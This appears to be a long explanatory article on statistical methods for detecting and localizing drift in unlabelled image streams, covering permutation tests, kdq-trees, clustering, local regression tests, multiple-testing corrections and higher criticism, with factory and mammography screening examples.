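# Detecting Drift in Image Streams: Why Local Statistical Tests Fail When the Signal Is Weak

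## What is drift in an image stream, and what would a test of it decide?

Drift is a change over time in the distribution behind a data stream. A vision model in a factory or hospital is trained on images collected before it is deployed, and the images it receives later may look different because cameras age, suppliers change, or a clinic buys a new scanner. The model still returns an answer for every image, but the answers may get worse. Drift monitoring is the area of statistics and machine learning that tries to detect such changes while the model is in use.

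*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how two London breast screening services ran Google's mammography model silently alongside their human readers over the winter of 2023–24. The researchers had used mammograms from around 2016 to set the score above which the model flags a woman for recall for further examination. After about two weeks, the model was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. New equipment was probably part of the reason. In the older data, the model had flagged 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor.

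Nobody could check the model's answers directly, because establishing which women had cancer takes 39 months of follow-up. The team monitored the recall rate instead. That rate also changes when a different mix of women attends, and Kelly and colleagues saw it vary considerably from week to week.

Production lines have the same problem, but it develops more slowly. Products gradually change in appearance as lighting, temperature and humidity shift, tools wear and new batches of material arrive, according to *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026). The effect on inspection models varies widely. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) measured how well three models separate defective items from good ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Artificial noise, blur, shadows and colour changes lowered one model's score from 90.7 to 48.6. Real changes of lighting,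 background and camera angle, on another set of photographs, lowered the three models' scores by only 1.6 to 3.7 points.

The monitor receives images, usually without labels. Its operator wants to know whether the images have changed, which ones, and whether the model still works.

### Changed images and changed answers

Write X for an image and T for its time of arrival. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *One or two things we know about concept drift*, treat the arrival time as random too: nature first draws a time T, then draws an image from D_T, the distribution in force at that time. The stream has drift if two independently drawn times have a positive chance of falling under different distributions. (A change too brief for any image to fall into it doesn't count.)

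Equivalently, drift means that an image X and its arrival time T are statistically dependent. Knowing when an image arrived gives information about its content if and only if the distribution differs between times. This definition is useful because dependence is symmetric, so under drift it is also possible to look at an image and guess, somewhat better than chance, when it arrived.

Y is the right answer for an image, such as "defective" or "cancer". When a hospital replaces its scanner, the images change, and so does P(X), but a tumour still counts as cancer. When a factory tightens its standards, so that a scratch it accepted last month now counts as a defect, P(Y|X) changes even though the images can stay the same. Researchers call a change in P(Y|X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift, though usage differs slightly. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept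 Drift Benchmark?*, reserve "virtual" for cases where P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not, whereas *One or two things we know about concept drift* applies it to any change in P(X).

A monitor without labels can detect only changes in P(X), so it cannot detect the tightened standard, however many images it collects. The word "virtual" is misleading, since a new scanner is a real change and can raise the share of women whom a model flags.

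### Which images changed

Drift detection means deciding whether and when the distribution has changed. Drift localization means deciding which images, or which regions of the space of possible images, the change affects. An inspector who knows only that something changed this week has thousands of photographs to go through. Localization narrows these to the affected photographs, where the inspector may be able to see the cause.

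"Affected" needs a definition, because drift is a property of a whole distribution and a single image has no distribution to change. The usual solution uses the dependence between X and T. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2026), in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*, define the drifted set as

L = {x : P(T | X = x) ≠ P(T)}.

In words, an image belongs to L if images like it arrive at different times from images in general.

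Suppose a camera photographs 100 assembled parts before a suspected change and 100 after. In each group, 90 parts have no visible screw. The other 10 have a brass screw in the old group and a steel screw in the new one, because the factory changed its supplier. Half of the 200 images are new. Half of the images without a visible screw are also new, so these images lie outside L. All of the steel-screw images are new and none of the brass-screw images are, so both kinds lie in L.

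The drifted set therefore contains old images as well as new ones. Probabilities add up to one, so whatever becomes more common must displace something else. If the steel screws had instead displaced a little of everything, every image would belong to L, most of them by a small margin. L is also the smallest part of the data that must be removed to make the drift disappear, and *One or two things we know about concept drift* derives it this way. Without the brass and steel screws, the remaining parts look the same before and after.

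### From two windows to an alarm

A monitor cannot measure the distribution at a single instant, so it compares a reference window of images from before the suspected change with a current window of later ones. The choice of windows partly determines what counts as drift. *Understanding Concept Drift* (Webb, Lee and colleagues, 2017) found large changes in airline flight records from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but very little change between the first week and the second. A monitor that compared single days would raise an alarm every weekend. When drift is gradual, a current window taken halfway through the change contains both old and new kinds of image, so it differs less from the reference window than a later one would.

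A test starts with a null hypothesis, the default explanation that the data may give us reason to reject. For detection, the null hypothesis is that both windows come from the same distribution. For localization, each image has its own null hypothesis, which is that drift does not affect that image. The test computes a statistic, a number that tends to be large under drift, and converts it into a p-value, the probability of a value at least that large if the null hypothesis is true.

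A permutation test gets this probability by shuffling the labels "old" and "new" among the images. If three old images have brightness 1, 2 and 3 and three new ones have brightness 4, 5 and 6, the new ones are brighter by 3 on average. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six images are labeled "new", and only the actual labeling makes the new images that much brighter, so the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

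Real windows have too many arrangements to list, so the test uses a random sample of them. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, compared 200 reference chest X-rays with 200 that they had blurred, rotated or otherwise altered. They pooled the 400 images and made 999 random splits into two groups of 200. If b of these splits gave a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value was (1 + b)/1000. With b = 19 that is 0.02, and the smallest possible value is 0.001. The method is popular for images because it needs no formula for the statistic's distribution. It is valid only if the images are interchangeable when there is no drift. Consecutive video frames aren't, because neighbouring frames resemble each other even without drift.

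The operator picks a level, often 0.05, and the monitor raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below it. The level fixes the false-alarm rate, the share of tests that raise an alarm when nothing has changed. At 0.05, a monitor that runs one test an hour on a stable stream gives a little over one false alarm a day. (The term has a second meaning. Iovine and colleagues use it for the share of alarms that are false, leaving out repeated alarms for the same drift, and that number also depends on how often real drift occurs.)

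Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when there is drift. A test with power 0.3 misses drift seven times out of ten, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed. Power depends heavily on the number of images. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) found this in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* when they raised the share of male patients in sets of hospital chest X-rays. With 500 images, the p-value never fell below 0.1, however large the increase. With 4,000, it fell below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. A small hospital may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

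Localization produces a score for each image, and researchers usually evaluate these scores by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifted image scores higher than a randomly chosen unaffected one. If two drifted images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two unaffected ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the drifted image scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Because ROC-AUC measures only the ranking, a method can have a high ROC-AUC without giving the operator a threshold for separating affected images from unaffected ones.

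None of these numbers measures harm to a model's performance. In Kore and colleagues' hospital data, a test on the images and the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020, with some delay, although the model's diagnostic accuracy hardly changed. Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the internal numbers of two classifiers in directions that left every output the same, and a test on those internal numbers raised an alarm all six times. The test was built to detect such shifts, so the alarms were not errors. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes testing medical AI first for changed data and, if that test raises an alarm, separately for worse performance.

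### Many dimensions, little signal

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers, and its dimension is the length of the list. Each picture in Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, has 28 × 28 pixels and so 784 dimensions. The mammography model in London required images of at least 3,000 × 2,000 pixels, or at least six million numbers per view. Many monitors replace the pixels with an embedding, the vector a trained network uses to represent the image. The smallest version of DINOv2, a widely used network, produces 384 numbers. Either way, each image becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more, and similar images are points that lie close together. Most localization methods check whether the proportions of old and new images among an image's neighbours match the proportions overall.

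A test's ability to detect drift depends on the signal, which is the size of the change divided by the typical random variation of the test statistic. Suppose brightness varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 10, and a monitor compares the average brightness of two windows of 100 images. The two averages typically differ by about 1.4 by chance. If a new lamp makes every image brighter by 1, the signal is 1/1.4, or 0.7, and a test at the 0.05 level detects the change roughly one time in nine. If a faulty lamp makes one image in ten brighter by 10, the average also moves by 1, and the test is about as unlikely to detect it. With 800 images in each window, the chance of detection rises to about one half.

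A signal can be weak because few images change or because all of them change slightly. Statisticians who run thousands of tests at once call the first kind of effect "rare" and the second "weak". *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) studies the two together and shows that some combinations of rarity and weakness are easy to handle, some are difficult but possible, and the rest are impossible.

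In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) varied both the strength of the change and the share of images altered in two standard image collections. They made changes such as adding noise, rotating images and removing part of one class, then counted how often a test on an image classifier's outputs detected the change at the 0.05 level. The table gives the proportion of changes detected, by the number of images in the current window. The rows for strength average over the shares of altered images, and the rows for share average over the strengths.

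| Kind of change | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 14% | 18% | 40% | 54% |
| Large | 78% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| In 10% of images | 24% | 28% | 54% | 66% |
| In all images | 61% | 70% | 84% | 86% |

Here, the test detected changes less often when they affected a tenth of 1,000 images than when they affected all of 50 images, so the larger sample did not make up for the changes being rarer.

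Localization doesn't help if a dirty lens slightly dims every photograph, because the list of affected images would include all of them. It is useful when few images change, but then it also has the fewest examples to work from. Hinder and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST use two windows of 60 images each, and 10 of the 120 images drift. In a harder experiment, the drifting images are photographs of a tench, a fish, with its head to the left before the change and to the right after it. This experiment needed windows of 250 images, with 98 of the 500 drifting, because no method did better than chance with fewer images.

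A real monitor will often be in that position, with a few hundred unlabelled images, hundreds of numbers for each, and a change that is rare or faint. It has to detect that the images have changed and identify which ones show the change. Methods that test one neighbourhood at a time often fail at this, and a different method would help only if the failure is caused by the methods rather than the data.

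## How do local tests pick out the images that drifted?

An operator who knows which images drifted can act on those images alone. In the example of the 200 photographed parts, steel screws replaced brass ones on a tenth of them. The factory could label the ten steel-screw images for retraining, drop the ten brass-screw images from its training set and keep the other 180. If it knew only that something had changed, it might label all 100 new images and throw away all 100 old ones. In quality control, the drifted images may also show a new kind of defect, and an inspector can take those parts off the line.

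Nearly all localization methods follow the same procedure, which *One or two things we know about concept drift* divides into four steps. The method first chooses a reference window and a current window. It then groups similar images from both windows and compares the share of images from the current window in each group with the share overall. Finally, it calibrates the result by working out how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the time of the change is uncertain, running a drift detector first can help, because a misplaced boundary gives some images the wrong time label, and these errors matter more when each group has few images.

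The third step estimates P(T | X = x) and P(T), the two quantities in the definition of the drifted set L. With two windows, T is either "old" or "new", so P(T) is the overall share of new images. Each image arrives only once, so P(T | X = x) can't be observed directly. The third step estimates it as the share of new images among those similar to x.

### One neighbourhood by hand

Suppose we group one of the steel-screw images with the 24 images most like it. The group might contain all ten steel-screw images, which are all new, and 15 images without a visible screw, eight of which are new. Then 18 of the 25 images, or 72%, would be new, compared with 50% overall.

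If drift did not affect these images, each would be equally likely to be old or new. Of the 2^25 = 33,554,432 possible sequences of 25 old or new images, 726,206 contain at least 18 new ones, so the probability of getting at least 18 is 0.0216. A group with too many old images would matter just as much, since the brass screws disappeared, so the test must also count seven or fewer new images. This doubles the p-value to 0.043, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

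The two windows together contain exactly 100 new images, so a permutation test shuffles 100 "new" labels among the 200 images. Each "new" label a group receives leaves fewer to draw from, so the count in a group varies slightly less than it would with coin tosses. The exact p-value from shuffling is 0.031.

The estimate of 72% is still far below the correct value of 100%, since every steel-screw image is new. It is too low because the group also included 15 unaffected images. A group of only the ten steel-screw images would have given ten new images out of ten and a coin-toss p-value of 0.002, but the operator doesn't know in advance which ten images belong together. The methods differ mainly in how they form the groups.

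### Grouping without the time labels

The kdq-tree is the oldest of these methods in common use. Dasu, Krishnan and colleagues designed it for streams of numerical data and described it in 2006 in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Detecting Changes in Multi-Dimensional Data Streams*. The method starts with one box that contains all the data and cuts it in half along the first coordinate. It then cuts each half along the second coordinate, and so on, returning to the first after the last. It stops cutting a box when the box holds too few points or its sides have reached a minimum length. It uses only the reference window to set the boxes, then counts how many points from each window fall into each box.

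Every cut goes through the middle of a box, regardless of where the data lie. By default, a box with fewer than 100 points is not cut further. This limit suited the experiments, where windows usually held 10,000 points, but it would allow hardly any cuts with windows of 100 images.

The kdq-tree detects drift using the Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. If a share p of the old points and a share q of the new points fall into a box, that box contributes p log₂(p/q), and the distance is the sum over all the final boxes. The method adds half a point to every count to avoid dividing by zero when a box is empty. The threshold comes from a bootstrap, a simulation that draws artificial data from the real data. The bootstrap draws 500 pairs of windows from the reference distribution, so there is no drift between them, and sets the threshold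 at the distance that only 1% of the pairs exceed.

That gives one answer for the whole batch. The individual terms of the sum can't serve as local scores, because a term is negative whenever a box has gained points. Dasu and colleagues instead borrow the Kulldorff scan statistic, which researchers use to find places where a disease is unusually common. It compares a box with everything outside it. If a box holds 7 of 100 old images and 18 of 100 new ones, the statistic is

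7 log₂(7/18) + 93 log₂(93/82) = 7.4.

A box with 12 old images and 13 new ones would score 0.07. The method can score both large boxes and the smaller ones inside them, but it cannot find a changed region that cuts across the boxes. *One or two things we know about concept drift* describes a simpler version, in which each final box counts as drifted if its Kullback–Leibler score exceeds a bootstrap threshold.

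A quad-tree also divides the space into boxes, but it halves every coordinate at once, so in two dimensions each box becomes four. For the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image, the first step would create more than 10^236 boxes, almost all of them empty. Dasu and colleagues cut along one coordinate at a time to avoid this growth.

Boxes can also separate images that belong together. Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, criticize trees for drawing boxes that run across several natural clusters, which makes a flagged region hard to interpret. Their method, EI-kMeans, starts from k-means, which assigns each image to the cluster with the closest average. EI-kMeans adjusts the clusters so that they hold similar numbers of images, and chooses the number of clusters so that none is too small to test.

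EI-kMeans then applies Pearson's chi-square test, which compares each observed count O with the count E expected without drift. A cluster with 7 old and 18 new images has an expected count of 12.5 for each. The old and new images each contribute (O − E)²/E = 2.42, for a total of 4.84. The method sums these contributions over all clusters and returns a single p-value, so strictly it is a global test. It can still help with localization, because the largest contributions show which clusters changed most.

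A cluster can hide drift if it loses as many images as it gains. The brass and steel screws could easily fall into one cluster, because they look much more like each other than like a part without a screw. That cluster would hold ten old images and ten new ones, so it would contribute zero. Liu and colleagues call such groups offset partitions and design their clusters to make them less likely. Boxes and neighbourhoods can hide drift in the same way.

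LDD-DIS, published in 2017, compares each image with its k nearest neighbours. When the two windows are the same size, the image's score is the number of neighbours from the other window divided by the number from its own window, minus 1. A score of zero means that equal numbers come from each window. If there is no drift and k is large, the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. The method estimates the spread of this distribution by shuffling the time labels, and flags images whose scores are unusually high or low.

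The normal approximation is poor when there are few neighbours. An old image with 7 old and 18 new neighbours scores 18/7 − 1 = 1.57, while a new image with the same neighbours scores 7/18 − 1 = −0.61. With shuffled labels, scores based on 25 neighbours have a standard deviation of about 0.5, so thresholds that leave 5% on each side lie near −0.8 and 0.8. LDD-DIS would therefore flag the old image and miss the new one. In the screw example, it should do the opposite, because the old images in that neighbourhood have no visible screw and the steel-screw images are all new. The asymmetry fades as k grows.

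### Grouping with the time labels

None of these methods uses the time labels to form its groups. If most of the differences between images come from lighting or the position of the part, the groups will mainly reflect lighting and position, and steel screws may be scattered among them.

Model-based localization, introduced in 2022, avoids this by training a model to predict from X whether an image is old or new (T). The model can be a decision tree, which sorts images by yes-or-no questions such as "is this number above 0.3?" until each reaches a final group, called a leaf. Training selects the questions that best separate old images from new ones, such as one that picks out steel screws rather than one about lighting, so the leaves tend to group together images from the parts of the data that drifted. The share of new images in a leaf is again an estimate of P(T | X = x).

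*Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) gives the procedure in its simplest form. A drift detector finds the time of the change, and each image gets the label "before" or "after". The procedure then sets one image aside, trains a model on all the others, and uses it to predict the label of the held-out image. It flags the image if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and the overall proportions of the two labels exceeds a threshold. It repeats this for every image, so 200 images require 200 trained models.

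With equal windows, a prediction of 72% new gives a score of

0.72 log₂(0.72/0.5) + 0.28 log₂(0.28/0.5) = 0.14.

The score, called informativity, measures how much information an image contains about its time of arrival. It is 0 for a prediction of 50% and 1 for a prediction of 100%. If the model's probabilities were exactly right, only the images in L would score above zero. Real predictions are never exact, so the threshold has to come from a permutation test. For nearest neighbours, decision trees and random forests, a formula can replace the permutations.

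Images used to form the groups cannot also be used to test them, as Hinder and colleagues point out in *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions*. A tree that keeps splitting until every leaf contains only old or only new images will fit its training data perfectly, even if the labels are random. If it then scored those same images, they would all appear to have drifted. The method must therefore either divide its images between the two tasks, which leaves fewer for each test, or train many models.

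A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Hinder and colleagues describe its use for localization as purely heuristic. The forest ranks the images by how strongly they seem to have drifted, but it gives no p-value, so it offers no control over false alarms.

A related method, drift segmentation, trains a tree on the actual arrival times and looks for groups within which the images have the same distribution of times. A group belongs to L if its distribution differs from the overall one. Because the method doesn't need a boundary between old and new images, it suits gradual drift, where any single boundary would be arbitrary.

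### The local regression test

Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, put the idea behind all these methods into its cleanest statistical form. Let Y be 1 for a new image and 0 for an old one, let π₁ be the overall share of new images, and let m(x) be the probability that an image like x is new. If f₀ and f₁ are the densities of old and new images, which describe how common each kind of image is in each window, Bayes' theorem gives

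m(x) = π₁f₁(x) / (π₁f₁(x) + π₀f₀(x)),

where π₀ = 1 − π₁. If the two densities are equal at x, they cancel and m(x) = π₁. If images like x have become more common, m(x) is larger than π₁, and if they have become rarer it is smaller. The test statistic is therefore (m(x) − π₁)².

Estimating m(x) is a regression problem, which means predicting the average of one quantity from others, and any regression method can be used. With nearest neighbours, the estimate is the share of neighbours that are new images. For the group of 25 it is 0.72, and the statistic is (0.72 − 0.5)² = 0.0484. Dividing this by 0.01, the variance of the share of heads in 25 fair coin tosses, gives 4.84, the same number as in the chi-square test.

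To calibrate the statistic, Kim and colleagues run a permutation test at every point of interest, using the same shuffles for all points. As printed, their p-value formula counts only shuffles that give a strictly larger value than the real labels, so it leaves out ties. This is harmless when ties are rare, but they are common when the statistic is a count out of 25. In the example, leaving them out would lower the p-value from 0.031 to about 0.009, so a test based on neighbour counts should include them.

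Each image now has its own p-value, and testing 200 images at a level of 0.05 would flag about ten even if nothing had changed. Kim and colleagues' examples use Hochberg's procedure, which limits the probability of any false flags to 0.05 under its assumptions. It compares the largest p-value with 0.05, the second largest with 0.05/2, the third largest with 0.05/3, and so on. Once a p-value is at or below its threshold, the procedure flags that image and all those with smaller p-values.

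When most images are unaffected, the procedure has to go far down the list, and the threshold approaches 0.05/200, or 0.00025. A group of 25 would then need at least 22 new images to be flagged, so the steel screws, with 18, would be missed. The monitor would also need about 4,000 shuffles for any p-value to reach that threshold.

Kim and colleagues tried the test on artificial pictures of 16 × 16 pixels, each divided into a black and a white part by a straight edge. Each sample had 100 pictures. In one sample, 90% of the edges came from one range of angles and positions and 10% from another. The other sample reversed these proportions. The test found most of the differences. This was a favourable case, because two numbers can describe each picture and every picture came from a region where the change was large.

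A more realistic application comes from astronomy. In *Local Two-Sample Testing*, Freeman, Kim and Lee (2017) compared heavy and light galaxies instead of old and new images. They summarized each Hubble telescope image by seven well-chosen measurements of the galaxy's shape, which are much easier to compare than thousands of pixels. They trained a random forest on the heaviest and lightest quarters of 1,787 galaxies, then tested 700 others. They corrected for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the expected share of false flags among all flags below 5%, a less strict goal than avoiding every false flag. The test placed 108 galaxies in regions where heavy galaxies were significantly more common, and 169 in regions where light ones were.

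Each method's score depends on how far the share of new images in a group is from the overall share. The table gives the scores for a group that contains 7 of the 100 old images and 18 of the 100 new ones. The methods use different scales, so their scores can't be compared.

| Method | How it groups images | Do time labels shape the groups? | Score | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kdq-tree | Boxes halved along each coordinate | No | Kulldorff statistic | 7.4 |
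| EI-kMeans | Clusters of similar size | No | Contribution to chi-square | 4.84 |
| LDD-DIS | Nearest neighbours | No | Ratio of the two windows, minus 1 | 1.57 for old images, −0.61 for new ones |
| Model-based localization | Leaves of a decision tree | Yes | Informativity | 0.14 |
| Local regression test | Depends on the regression method | No for nearest neighbours, yes for a random forest | (m(x) − π₁)² | 0.048 |

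### What a flag means

A local test judges an image by its neighbours, so it can flag an image that has not itself drifted. For example, an image of a part without a visible screw may have all ten steel-screw images among its 25 nearest neighbours. The test may then flag it because its neighbourhood contains too many new images, even though parts without a visible screw are exactly as common as before.

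The permutation test doesn't protect against this error. Shuffling all the labels simulates the case where no images have drifted, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee on false alarms holds only in that case. If some images have drifted, the test doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate for the rest.

Landa, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Two-Sample Testing over Graphs and Point-Clouds by Random-Walk Distributions*, consider this a major limitation. They argue that without assumptions about how smoothly the densities vary, a finite sample can show only that the densities differ somewhere in a neighbourhood, not at one particular point. With a general regression model, it is hard to say how far that neighbourhood extends.

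They therefore test neighbourhoods that are fixed before anyone looks at the labels. These could be clusters or sets of weights that decrease with distance from an image. Their own method links similar images in a network and takes a random walk from each image, with longer walks giving larger neighbourhoods. If the test finds too many new images in a neighbourhood, they conclude that at least one image there is of a kind that has become more common. So in the factory, an inspector should look through all 25 photographs in the group, ten of which show a steel screw.

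## Why does testing small groups of images lose so much power?

Dividing a batch into many groups leaves each local test with little data, which lowers power even when the images have few dimensions and the groups are well chosen.

### Twenty groups of 25

Suppose a monitor has 250 old and 250 new images and sorts them into 20 groups of 25 without using the time labels. Drift has affected eight groups. In four of them, each image is new with probability 0.7, and in the other four, with probability 0.3. In the remaining twelve groups, the probability is 0.5.

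The monitor runs 20 tests, so it uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests to keep the probability of even one false flag at or below 0.05. The threshold for each test is therefore 0.05/20, or 0.0025. A group with 20 new images has a p-value of 0.0041, which is above the threshold, and a group with 21 has a p-value of 0.0009, which is below it. The monitor therefore flags a group only if it contains at least 21 new images or at most four.

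A group that is 70% new contains 17.5 new images on average, and it reaches the 21 needed for a flag only 9% of the time. A group that is 30% new contains 7.5 on average and is flagged equally rarely, when it has 4 or fewer. On average the monitor flags 0.7 of the eight affected groups, and in 47% of batches it flags none.

Smaller groups lose even more power. With 50 groups of ten, the threshold is 0.001, but even a group made up entirely of new images has a p-value of 0.002, so the monitor can never flag anything. Larger groups help if they combine images that changed in the same direction. Merging the affected groups in matching pairs gives groups of 50, and the monitor flags each of these 45% of the time. Merging a group that is 70% new with one that is 30% new hides the drift completely. To flag a group that is 70% new 80% of the time, the monitor would need about 90 images in each of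 the 20 groups, or 1,800 in all.

Landa and colleagues measure the signal in a group as the number of images times the square of the average tilt, which is the difference between the group's share of new images and the overall share. If half of all images are new, a group of 25 that is 70% new has a signal of 25 × 0.2² = 1. Doubling the tilt therefore increases the signal as much as quadrupling the number of images.

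Groups can be even smaller in real experiments. In Hinder and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST test, the ten drifting images belong to one class that disappears and another that replaces it. If each class has five images, even a perfect group contains only five, all from the same window. Its p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625, before any correction.

### Less strict corrections

Part of the loss comes from the Bonferroni correction. Without it, the monitor would flag any group with 18 or more new images, or with seven or fewer. It would find 51% of the affected groups, but it would also flag about one balanced group in every two batches.

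*Fundamental Limits of Exact Support Recovery in High Dimensions* (Gao and Stoev, 2018) reviews two refinements of Bonferroni's method. Šidák's version raises the threshold, here from 0.0025 to 0.00256. Holm's version relaxes the threshold after each flag, to 0.05/19, then 0.05/18, and so on. Neither helps in this example. A group with 20 new images would pass Holm's threshold only after the monitor had flagged eight others.

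The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure makes a larger difference because it limits only the false discovery rate, the expected share of false flags among all flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/20, the next with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. It then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and flags that group and all those before it.

In the example, a group with 20 or five new images now counts as a discovery if at least two groups are that extreme. A group with 19 or six new images counts if at least six groups are that extreme. The procedure finds about 1.5 of the eight affected groups on average, twice as many as Bonferroni. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* describes the procedure as suited to signals that are rare but strong. When signals are both rare and weak, it still controls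 false discoveries but makes very few discoveries.

The group counts contain more information than the flags. The monitor flags few of the images in affected groups. If it instead ranked all 500 images by how far their group is from balanced, the ROC-AUC would be 0.86, with every image in an affected group counted as drifted.

### Adding the groups together

Suppose the monitor had a list of the eight groups that changed and the direction of each change. It could count the new images in the four groups that gained images and the old images in the four that lost images. The expected total is 140 out of 200, compared with 100 by chance. The chance count has a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25), or 7.1, so the expected total is about 5.7 standard deviations from chance. A single affected group is only 2 standard deviations from chance, and combining eight groups multiplies this by √8.

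The directions are essential. If the monitor only counted the new images across all eight groups, the expected count would be 100 out of 200 with or without drift.

A real monitor has to learn the directions from the data, and it can't use the same labels for this and for the test. Suppose it did, and took each group's majority, old or new, as that group's direction of change. In 20 balanced groups, chance alone would put the majorities about 40 images above an even split in total. The real drift in the example also moves 40 images, so a monitor that ignored this effect could easily report drift when there was none.

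The monitor could instead use 12 images from each group to guess the direction and the other 13 to test the guess. The guess would be right for 92% of the affected groups. But the monitor couldn't identify the affected groups, so it would have to include the twelve balanced groups, which add only noise. Testing all 20 groups together in the guessed directions would give a result about 2.2 standard deviations from chance on average, down from 5.7.

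The chi-square test in EI-kMeans squares each group's deviation, so gains and losses both count as positive and their directions aren't needed. In the example, it would detect the drift from the 20 counts more than nine times out of ten, but it gives one p-value for the whole batch. With the same counts, each affected group has only a 9% chance of being flagged after Bonferroni correction.

### Better groups or more images to test

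Using the time labels to learn the groups leaves fewer images for testing, just as learning the groups' directions does. Hinder and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because groups formed without the labels may fit the drift badly.

If the monitor uses 12 of every 25 images to form its groups, 13 are left for each test. With 20 groups and a Bonferroni correction, the test can flag a group only if all 13 images come from the same window. A group that is 70% new would be flagged 1% of the time, down from 9% when the test used all 25 images. If learning the groups raised the share of new images to 90%, the test would flag the group 25% of the time. The share would have to reach about 83% to match the original 9%.

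A good learner could also form fewer groups. If it put all the images with the same tilt together, each test would use more images and the correction would be milder. But it would have to discover this grouping from a few hundred images, which is also difficult when the signal is weak. Hinder and colleagues point out that even moderate numbers of groups and test images leave few images per group, and they propose conformal prediction to use more of the data for learning.

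### Knowing that something changed, but not what

In 1976, John Tukey told his students about a psychologist who had run 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would give 12.5 on average. Tukey suggested testing the number of significant results by subtracting the expected number and dividing by the standard deviation. This gives the psychologist a score of −0.43. A score of 2 or more would suggest that at least some of the effects were real.

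*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) developed this idea into a test called higher criticism. The test calculates Tukey's score at many significance levels and takes the largest, because nobody knows in advance which level will show the effect best. In the 20-group example, an average of 0.9 groups would have a p-value of 0.043 or less by chance, and the drift raises that average to 4.6. That gives a score of about 4.1, even though few groups would be significant after a correction.

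With many tests, we can sometimes detect that some scores have been raised without being able to tell which ones. Donoho and Jin simulated a million test scores and raised 1,000 of them by 2.04 standard deviations. The Bonferroni cutoff for a million tests is 5.33, which only about one in 2,000 of the raised scores would reach. At a cutoff of 4.08, about 23 scores would pass by chance, and the raised scores add about 21 more. The total is more than four standard deviations above the number expected by chance, which is strong evidence that some scores have been raised. But about half of the scores that pass do so by chance, and 979 of the 1,000 raised scores fall below the cutoff.

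The cutoff of 4.08 is twice the size of the shift. Donoho and Jin prove that this is the most informative cutoff when signals are weak, because ordinary scores become rare faster than raised ones as the cutoff increases. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* reports 100 simulations with almost the same numbers, in which higher criticism clearly separated data with raised scores from data without them.

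*Estimation and confidence sets for sparse normal mixtures* distinguishes three regions. In the undetectable region, no test can reliably tell whether there is a signal. In the detectable region, a test can, and in part of that region, called the classifiable region, the signals can also be separated from the noise. In the rest of the detectable region, an operator can know that something changed but not what changed.

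The boundaries have exact formulas in the limit of many tests. Suppose N^(1−β) of N groups have changed, and each changed group's score shifts by √(2r ln N) standard deviations. A larger β means rarer changes. Gao (2019), in *Five Shades of Grey*, calculates how large r must be for several ways of locating the changes and compares these values with the detection boundary. The table applies the formulas to 10,000 groups, ten of which have changed (β = 0.75). The last column gives the group size that would produce the required shift if 70% of the images in each changed group were new.

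| Goal | r must exceed | Shift in standard deviations | Images per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something changed | (1 − √(1−β))² | 2.1 | 29 |
| Find nearly all changed groups, with a small share of false flags | β | 3.7 | 86 |
| Find nearly all changed groups, with no false flags | 1 | 4.3 | 115 |
| Find every changed group, with a small share of false flags | (√β + √(1−β))² | 5.9 | 215 |
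| Find every changed group, with no false flags | (1 + √(1−β))² | 6.4 | 259 |

(The formula for detection holds when β is at least 0.75. Between 0.5 and 0.75 it is β − 0.5.)

Locating nearly all the changed groups takes about three times as many images as detecting the change, and locating every one without error takes about nine times as many. A better correction can't close this gap. Gao proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure reaches the boundaries that apply when a small share of false flags is allowed, and that Bonferroni's reaches those that apply when none are. Below each boundary, every method that flags groups by comparing their scores with a cutoff fails, even if it chooses the cutoff from the data.

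Detection can't be harder than localization, because a method that reliably finds the changed groups has also detected the change. But a method can detect a change without finding the changed groups, and a good method for one task may be poor at the other. Donoho and Jin show that when the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is used only to detect whether anything has changed, it has the same detection boundary as Bonferroni. Both need stronger signals than higher criticism does when β is below 0.75.

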